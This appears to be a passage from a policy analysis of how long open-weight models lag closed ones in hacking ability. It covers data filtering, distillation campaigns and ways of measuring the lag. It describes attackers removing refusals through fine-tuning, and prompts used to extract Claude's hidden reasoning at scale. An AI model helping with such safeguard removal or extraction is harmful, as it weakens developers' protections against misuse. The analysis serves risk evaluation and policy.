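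Filtering did much worse in a different kind of model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) studied Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on related species, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted sequences from a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted familiar harmless ones. More distant groups were much harder, and in one case 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A filter seems to work poorly when an attacker can train on data closely related to what was removed.

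The effect of filtering also depends on how much data is removed. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving, and found no clear disadvantage in biology, so halving the data on a subject evidently leaves a model plenty to learn from.

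None of this is likely to keep exploit-writing at zero. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. A developer could remove guides to attacking browsers, but exploit-writing also depends on understanding memory, compilers and other people's code, which a useful coding model needs too. A filtered model could probably also look up many of the missing techniques.

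### Who could do the training

Z.ai's result shows how much a large developer can improve a base model it already knows well. A small group that downloaded GLM-5.2 would have the same starting weights and a published description of the learning method, but it wouldn't have Z.ai's environments, graders, teacher models or computing clusters.

Training GLM-5.2 is far more demanding than running it. According to noze, a program called colibri can run the model slowly on about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of it from disk as it goes. For training, the model's 753 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each, not counting working memory, so the trainer has to split the model across many processors. The trainer also has to generate and grade a huge number of long attempts.

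The public record suggests that few people train released models further. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions, but only three fine-tuned ones. But private versions don't appear there, and a criminal group or an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to upload its own.

A lone attacker could therefore probably remove refusals and perhaps bring out a skill that needs only a few good examples. For a group with a million dollars, the closest evidence is the gpt-oss study, which found little gain in hacking. That result may understate what is possible now, because the study used a much smaller model from 2025. Another AI developer is more likely to make a large improvement. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets other companies modify it freely, so a competitor with its own training environments could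 skip the most expensive stage of training. The first open-weight model to score above zero on a test might therefore come from a different company than the one whose model the evaluators tested.

An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by reporting what further training, if any, the model had been given when it scored zero. A good test of the released weights, with refusals removed, covers most of what a lone attacker could do. To cover what the million-dollar group could do, the evaluator needs to do an actual training run with realistic data. No evaluator can test in advance what a developer will gain from another two months of post-training. GLM-5.3's weights are now public too, so the next developer can start from a model that already solves 105 ExploitGym tasks.

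## What open developers gain from distilling closed models

An open-weight developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger closed model, a method called distillation. Distillation could give the open-weight model a new ability fairly quickly, unless the closed model's developer withholds the outputs that show that ability. How long open-weight models keep scoring zero may therefore depend partly on who can query the closed model and what they can ask it about.

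Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The dispute is over competitors distilling a model without permission, which the American companies' terms of service forbid.

### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing broken programs. It starts by collecting prompts, each containing a broken program and an instruction to fix it. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such collections contain around a million prompts, and that getting good ones is now often the hardest part.

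The open developer sends the prompts to the teacher and saves its responses. For a long task, these include every command the teacher ran and its result. The most valuable part is the reasoning trace, which the model writes before it answers. Closed developers often hide the trace, and Lambert thinks that answers without it would be very hard to train on. The open developer then filters the records, for instance by running each repaired program and discarding the records of those that still fail. Finally, it fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text piece by piece.

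After that, the student usually goes through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The teacher's records show what a good run looks like but don't show how to recover from mistakes that only the student makes. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the big gains come at this later stage and that distilled data mostly provides a starting point for it.

"Distillation" had a narrower meaning in 2015, when Google researchers trained a student model to match the probability its teacher gave every possible output. Developers of closed models don't reveal enough for that, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so anyone copying these models has to work from the text they produce.

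### What the student learns

In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether this kind of copying worked. Stanford's Alpaca was one of several cheap models that imitated OpenAI's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande and colleagues, found that people rated such models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but that the models had mostly picked up its style and had hardly improved on tasks that the copied data barely covered. Later that year Microsoft's Orca got better results by copying step-by-step explanations as well as answers.

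The datasets have also grown. According to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Alpaca's dataset had about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning dataset from 2025, has about 10 billion.

In 2025, DeepSeek showed how much a student model could learn from reasoning traces by fine-tuning smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model. Anson Ho collects the results in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). They include scores on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, which contains hard science questions.

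| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student's score was 86% as high as its teacher's on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME, which is harder. On GPQA it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A student can therefore score close to its teacher on one test and still fail most of a harder one.

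Ho also warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 model, reports that its team and the OpenThoughts team both had great trouble switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model was often a better teacher.

None of those tests involves exploits. The most relevant claim comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which says that in the company's own research, distilling a frontier model helped a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no scores, so it's hard to know whether the effect would lift an exploit score above zero. An increase is plausible, though, because much of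 exploit-writing is ordinary debugging.

### Millions of exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which focused on coding and tool use. It attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which also covered data analysis, computer use and vision, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which used some of them to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

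The later figures are much larger. The table uses Anthropic's counts as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* and adds a daily average because the periods differ in length.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
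| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign targeted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. According to Anthropic, a fixed prompt made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer, mostly on software engineering and other long tasks, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Another developer tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

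OpenAI has made similar accusations. In a February memo to a US House committee, it said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide their origin, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo and adds that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

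Some parts of Anthropic's claim are better supported than others. Anthropic can reliably count requests in its own logs, but attributing them to developers is harder because they came through resellers. It relied on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching reports from other companies, and it says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. But one pool of accounts that it links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the figures for each developer are probably less exact than they look. It is hardest to establish how much the exchanges improved any particular model, and outsiders cannot check that.

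The accused companies have said little. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry also defended distillation as a common and neutral practice, which isn't quite a denial that the companies did it.

The argument over Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 shows why the distinction matters. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The dates favour the researchers. Fable 5 was public for only a few days in June and then again from 1 July, and Lambert thinks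 it probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Anthropic does mention one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, so somebody was apparently trying. But K3 was itself released in July, so outputs collected that month could hardly explain its capabilities.

### How many months is it worth?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has said that he had seen no good analysis of how much distillation contributes. The existing attempts mostly measure things such as the amount of data or the computing power saved, without estimating how many months open developers gain.

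In February Interconnects estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion, so this was enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, but that judgement needs updating because DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times as large. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, far more than anyone would need to repeat the R1 experiment, which used about 4 billion.

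In Epoch AI's essay, Ho notes that some Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the computing power of the leading closed ones, and asks whether distillation could make up the difference. For models distilled from R1, the saving in initial training was several-fold on GPQA and far greater on MATH. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks the tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

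A rough conversion into months is possible. Suppose distillation divides the computing power that a developer needs by s. Suppose also that the developer's effective computing power, counting better methods as well as more chips, grows by a factor of g each year. The time saved, in months, is then

12 × ln(s) / ln(g)

If s is 3 and g is 10, distillation saves a little under six months. If g is 4 instead, it saves nearly ten months. Under the first estimate, an open-weight developer that is six months behind would be about a year behind without distillation.

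Both inputs are guesses, and the answer is probably too high. Distillation doesn't save computing power in the reinforcement learning that follows, which is a growing share of the work. A developer that lost access to closed models would also find substitutes. Beren points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could do the same but prefer distillation because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by the investor Kevin Xu, predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies.

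These commentators have interests in the matter. Beren works at Zyphra, which distils from other models, Lambert has built open ones, and Anthropic sells the model that others are copying. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Toner, who has studied US-China competition for years, finds strong evidence that distillation happens but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up. Most of what they say is compatible with distillation contributing a few months, but it would be hard to rule out one month or eight.

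Distillation clearly shortens the wait before copying can begin. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

### When the useful outputs are out of reach

In spring 2026 open-weight developers couldn't buy Mythos Preview's exploits because only Anthropic's partners had access to the model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Fable 5 is public, but its hacking requests fall back to the older, weaker Opus 4.8, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026), so a distiller who asks for an exploit gets Opus 4.8's attempt. These restrictions keep open developers from directly distilling the newest models' exploits, which should make the lag longer for exploits than for ordinary programming, where the newest model answers requests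 itself.

The loss matters most when a model still scores zero, because reinforcement learning needs some successes. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the developer runs 64 attempts per task, only 0.6% of tasks will produce a success. If training on a few hundred of the teacher's exploits raised the success rate to 1%, that share would rise to 47%. Lambert likewise expects distillation to be most useful when a model moves into a new field.

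Beren doesn't think this first step is much of an obstacle. A developer can sample many attempts, keep the best, fine-tune on them and repeat. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 entirely by reinforcement learning, without starting from any reasoning examples, and it worked, though less efficiently. Beren thinks the real difficulties are building varied practice environments and graders that a model can't fool. Exploit-writing suits this approach fairly well, because a program can reward intermediate milestones long before the model completes an attack. Skills that need a laboratory or an expert's judgement to check would be harder to train without a teacher, so blocking the relevant outputs should delay them for longer.

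GLM-5.3 is the best evidence so far that open developers can approach a closed model's performance without copying it directly. It came close to Mythos Preview four months after that model was announced, and there is no sign that Z.ai had access to it. GLM-5.3 also far outscored Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models that Alibaba copied, on ExploitGym, so if Z.ai distilled models like those, it far surpassed its teachers at exploits. GPT-5.5 would have been a more useful teacher because it scored about as well as GLM-5.3, and US agencies allege that Chinese developers targeted OpenAI's models too.

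General distillation may still have helped. Anthropic's count for Zhipu covers June and July, between the announcements of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Z.ai said that every gain came from post-training, but that could include distillation, since fine-tuning on another model's outputs is a form of post-training.

Open developers can also use closed models to build practice tasks faster. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its reinforcement learning environments. A model trained in such environments may benefit a good deal from Claude even if its training data contains little text that Claude wrote. Blocking exploit requests wouldn't prevent this kind of help, because most of the work looks like normal software engineering.

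The block also matters less once any open-weight model has the skill. Other developers can then distill from that model, using its full reasoning and output probabilities, and nobody can ban their accounts. Developers already do this for general skills. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Restricting a closed model may therefore delay the first open-weight exploit more than later ones.

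### Telling copying from independent progress

A student model that claims to be Claude or overuses its teacher's characteristic phrases is only weak evidence of distillation. This behaviour suggests that the student trained on the teacher's text, but its developer could have collected that text from the public internet. Shared phrases are also very weak evidence of where a model learned to control memory in a browser.

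Cutting off distillation would be more informative. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results in October, new safeguards had reduced the data distillers could get by 90% to 99%. If general distillation keeps open-weight developers close, those that relied most on Claude should fall behind in ordinary programming as well as in exploits. If their own reinforcement learning matters more, neither gap should change much. If only the exploit gap widens, that would suggest that the missing exploit records are the problem.

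However, the cut may be too small to show this. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in the R1 experiment, though those exchanges may be less useful without the reasoning. Distillers can also turn to other companies' models. A model released in the autumn could have trained on data from before the safeguards, so the first useful comparisons will probably involve models from 2027.

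A laboratory could get an answer sooner by experimenting on three copies of an open-weight model that scores zero on full exploits. It would fine-tune the first on a closed model's programming records, with all security work removed, and train the second by reinforcement learning on automatically graded exploit tasks. The third would get both kinds of training, and all three would have the same total computing budget. Testing the copies on bugs new to all of them would show whether general distillation can raise the score above zero by itself, and how much it adds to a developer's own reinforcement learning. The laboratory would need permission from the closed model's developer and would have to keep the trained copies private.

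## How the delay between closed and open models is measured

Published figures for how far open-weight models trail closed ones run from about two months to more than a year. Most of them come from the same simple method: take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract one release date from the other. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

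gap = D − T

where D is the day the open-weight model came out and T is the earliest day on which any closed model had reached its score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60, and the calculation gives no hint of when an open-weight model will get there.

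### Sixteen months or one

Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That November, TIME, reporting on an Epoch AI study, wrote that the model had matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. But Epoch AI wrote in October 2025 that the model had been on par with the best closed model of its day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a month older.

Both figures can be right, because sixteen months is a forward lag, counted from GPT-4's release, and one month is a backward lag, counted back to the latest closed model that was no better than Llama. They differ so much because open-weight models stayed below GPT-4 for more than a year, then overtook it and several later closed models in quick succession. The one-month figure from summer 2024 would have greatly underestimated the wait for someone who asked in March 2023 when an open-weight model would match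 GPT-4.

For any single pair of models, the two lags are the same interval. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and 4.3 months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek R1 passed several of the score levels o1-preview had set. The lags differ only in whether they assign those 4.3 months to September or to January. This matters when the time to match a level is getting longer or shorter, or when an open-weight developer passes several levels in one release. A model that passes five levels on the same day ends five waits, and the usual method records only the shortest.

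The available figures nearly all describe waits that are already over, whereas the wait behind a zero has only started.

### Eight points and four months

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These figures seem inconsistent, because the closed frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

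Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Because index scores contain error, Epoch AI recalculated the whole index many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. If the open-weight model beat a closed one in at least 5% of those samples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up, so a model that is probably weaker can still qualify. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six. At 14 points a year, those two extra months amount to a little over two points.

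The best closed score also rises in steps, so the measured lag can change suddenly. In Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5 reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025 and stayed on top until Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November. On 19 April 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.1, with 149.9, just below GPT-5. Under the strict rule, the last day on which no closed model beat it was 6 August 2025, 256 days earlier. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Because that beat GPT-5, the last such day moved to 17 November, and a 1.7-point gain cut the lag to 154 days.

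Even 154 days is shorter than the wait a forecaster would have had to predict, because Epoch AI counts from the last day a closed model was at the top, whereas a forward lag counts from the first. GPT-5 came out 256 days before Kimi K2.6 passed it, so the forward lag was over eight months. If ties count, Kimi may also have caught up with the closed models of November and December, which scored at most 2.6 points more, and its lag on the day of release would then be only 75 days. The same scores can therefore put Kimi two and a half, five or more than eight months behind on the same day, depending on how the lag is measured.

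The longer estimates of the delay are the better guide when open models score zero. A result of eighteen exploits to none can't be treated as a tie, and defenders' preparation time starts when the closed model appears, not when another closed model overtakes it.

### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI's July 2026 study is more relevant to exploits than any general index, because AISI ran its own hacking tests on both closed and open-weight models. Its 70 short tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, website attacks and cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months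 before it.

The match at expert level is based on only eight tasks. If two models each solved half of them, the standard error of each score would be about 18 percentage points, so a moderate real difference could easily go undetected. This uncertainty matters because the expert tasks most resemble those on which open-weight models score zero.

AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step company network that GPT-5.5 once finished. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, ending up level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months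 older and was never among the leading closed models at hacking. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

AISI's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" spans results on different kinds of task and is not an error bar. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks, and DeepSeek's result on long attacks falls outside those bounds. AISI gives less weight to the cyber ranges used to test long attacks because it has fewer of them. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't keep a long task going. But for someone interested in exploits, the longer figure is probably more relevant, since an attempt on ExploitBench can take hundreds of turns. The cyber ranges are also easier than attacking a real, well-defended company, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

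AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, although the two ranges overlap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at NIST, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

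AISI declined to assume that the four-to-seven-month lag it had measured would apply to the April jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Open-weight models scored zero that spring on tests of abilities that were new in the April models, so the four to seven months is how long they took to reach the previous level of capability.

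AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, which favours the expensive ones. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Where repeated attempts help, comparing models at equal cost would shorten the measured lag.

### The estimates side by side

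Other groups have used different tests and rules. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research company SemiAnalysis, divided recent history into eras and measured forwards from the first closed model of each era to when open-weight models passed it. Lyptus Research compared the time horizons from its study of hacking ability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own suite of benchmarks. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model passing each level and an open-weight model passing it.

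| Source and date | What the tests cover | Lag in months | Method | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024, in TIME | General ability | About 12 | Matching open-weight models to earlier closed ones | Rounded; 16 for GPT-4's level |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3.5 | Average over levels that both sides had reached | 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4–8 | Estimate in its Frontier AI Trends Report | Given as a range |
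| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 | Comparison of time horizons | Horizons change with the token budget |
| CAISI, tests of April 2026 | General ability | About 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against earlier American models | One open-weight model |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 | Daily average, with ties counted as matches | 6 if ties don't count |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, May 2026 | Mixed | 4–6 public, 8–10 private | Time between first closed and first open-weight model past each level | About 110 waits of varying quality |
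| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 | Best open-weight model on its release | 2.2 to 9.8 for earlier releases |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | Closed models with similar results | The two ends come from different tests |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Long agent tasks | 4.8–6 | Forwards from the first closed model of the era | Depends on which model came first |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Position of the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI | Some scores rest on few tests |

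The second-to-last column shows that almost every row uses a different measure. Epoch AI's 2025 figure, for example, is an average over score levels, while its 2026 figure is an average over days. A long period without a good open-weight release affects a daily average much more, because every day of it counts. Epoch AI describes the newer gap as slightly larger, but four months is well inside the interval around the older estimate, and the change of method could explain the difference.

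The lag in hacking also appears to grow between the July and October estimates, but much of that increase is the seven weeks after GLM-5.3's planned release in which no better open-weight model appeared. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Barry's October figure. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the Cyber ECI, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry counted back from October, but Z.ai had planned to publish the weights on 28 August. Counting to that date instead, as AISI does, gives a lag of roughly four to six months, which is no worse than AISI's result for GLM-5.2.

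The choice of test can matter even more than the choice of dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index it was level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap that yaroslavvb recorded for any leading open-weight model. It was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, more than seven on AISI's main simulated network and about eight on CAISI's suite. An evaluator could therefore cite a credible figure for the same model either to reassure the public or to alarm it.

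### Waits that have not ended

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines at every score both had reached. The average excludes scores above the best open-weight score because no open-weight model had reached them.

The best open-weight model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at about 140, while the closed frontier was at 150. OpenAI's o3 had scored 144 in April, and by the end of October, more than six months later, no scored open-weight model had matched it. That delay was already longer than the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the average, but the average excluded it because it had no end date. Epoch AI warned that the latest gap probably looked larger than it was, because it had too few results to score newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b.

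If no open-weight model has yet matched a level that a closed model set, the delay is censored data, like a zero score. The time elapsed so far is only a lower limit on the delay. Leaving out these unfinished delays makes the average too short, because short delays finish first. Of the levels that closed models set in the past six months, the average can include only those that an open-weight model matched within six months. A level that takes a year to match is left out until the year is up.

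One remedy is to group finished waits by the date they ended, as the analysis of 17 benchmarks does. Its figure for spring 2026 covers the waits that ended around then, however long ago they began. That figure is a fair estimate for waits that are just starting if the typical wait isn't changing, but it is too low if waits are growing longer. According to the same analysis, the gap has been growing since DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, whereas Cloutier and colleagues find that the time to catch up has roughly halved from each era to the next.

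Epoch AI's daily method from May 2026 also reduces the problem, because it captures long gaps between open-weight releases. But it still measures the age of the closed-model score that open-weight models have matched, and doesn't show how long the newest closed-model score will remain unmatched. On 28 May, Gemini 3 Pro's score was 191 days old, and the best open-weight model was still nearly two points below it.

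In October, open models had also not yet matched Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI. Mythos Preview scored 165, five points above GLM-5.3, and had been announced more than six months earlier, in April, so the delay for its level would be longer than that. The "6 to 7 months" in Barry's title is how much earlier closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had meanwhile reached 171. If Anthropic was right to treat GLM-5.3 as similar to Mythos Preview, the delay on exploit-writing was much shorter than on this index.

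### Tests that developers can train for

In the 17-benchmark analysis, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are at least partly secret. The most obvious explanation is that developers can train for a test they can see, even without cheating. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can raise a score just by building practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests and thinks their developers may chase public scores more aggressively.

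The private figure also has problems, several of which make the gap look too large. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep the secret questions from the developer, and a poorly configured host can lower the score. OpenAI has had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, which counts as private. The semi-private questions of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are sent to the developer's servers whenever someone tests a closed model. If either exposure raised a closed model's score, the delay was measured from too early a date. The first model to pass a level is also often one that scored higher than usual by chance, and closed models have more chances to do so because testers usually try more of them than open-weight models.

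But private benchmarks may still overstate how capable open-weight models are. A secret test often resembles public ones, and developers train on that kind of task. Closed developers also have more paying customers and so get more feedback from real work, which no benchmark fully captures. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their mix of tests, but their staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it.

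The delay on a test that few developers would think to prepare for falls between the public and private figures. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes a benchmark based on 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

It isn't clear which figure suits a test of exploits. Developers can train models on old browser bugs as easily as on old mathematics problems, so a first success on ExploitBench might come early. But a model that has learned to exploit a wide range of old browser bugs has learned much of the dangerous skill. Training for the test would make the result misleading mainly if the model had memorised the particular bugs in it, and an evaluator could check for this by adding bugs that were unpublished when the model was trained.

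Cloutier and colleagues argue that each benchmark also belongs to a particular era and stops being informative once the best models have nearly full marks. An open-weight model can then catch up on the benchmark while the closed model's score has almost no room to rise. Near the bottom of the scale, the floor effect makes the ranking of models unreliable. When yaroslavvb applied today's hard index to the models of early 2024, a small model called Solar Mini ranked above open-weight models that were clearly stronger at the time, and he had to remove it by hand. A lag calculated from the difference between two open-weight models' near-zero scores is meaningless.

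### Which closed model started the clock

Measuring the lag requires choosing which closed model came first, and people disagree about the choice. For long agent tasks, Cloutier and colleagues tried two starting models. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Most specialists regard Opus 4.5 as the start of the era of long agent tasks because it was so reliable in use, but GPT-5.2 did better on the tests.

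The measured delay also depends on the score an open-weight model must reach to count as having caught up. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview. DeepSeek R1 came out only 4.3 months after o1-preview, but it scored about 12 points too low on their mix of reasoning tests. DeepSeek's updated version closed the gap in May 2025, about four months after the original R1.

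Missing results make the measured lag too short if the earliest capable closed model was never tested, because the count starts too late, and too long if the earliest capable open-weight model was never tested, because the count ends too late. The 17-benchmark analysis rejected levels where an untested model would probably have changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the researchers overruled it in a few cases.

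Developers also finish training closed models some time before releasing them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 about 23 months after that training ended, compared with 16 months after GPT-4's release. They estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, the release of Fable 5 came 114 days later. Open-weight developers also wait before releasing their models, so measuring between the dates when training ended changes the gap only by the difference between the two delays. A forecaster who wants to know how long it takes to reproduce an advance should add that difference. But the months before a closed model's release didn't benefit defenders who had no access to it then.

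The measured delay also depends on which open-weight models are counted. The leading ones are far too large for most home computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, so a person working at home may have to wait months longer for the same performance than a company with a rack of servers.

A forecaster could measure the lag on ExploitBench from 7 April 2026, using Mythos Preview, or from 23 April, using GPT-5.5. The dates are only 16 days apart, but an open-weight model needs eighteen exploits to match Mythos Preview and only one to match what GPT-5.5 did in OpenAI's own software. A forecast of the lag therefore means little unless it specifies which model is to be matched.

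## Whether past delays will hold for the next capability

Every measured lag comes from an ability that open-weight models already have. Using these lags to predict when the models will gain an ability on which they still score zero requires two assumptions, either of which could be wrong. The first is that the new ability will be about as hard to reproduce as the old ones, and the second is that whoever reproduces it will publish the weights.

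### How far ahead the closed model jumped

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into its Cyber ECI and compared the newest models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

Suppose that open-weight models follow the same line L months late, and that a closed model appears J months ahead of it. The line takes J months to reach the closed model's level, and open-weight models get there L months after that:

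forward lag = L + J

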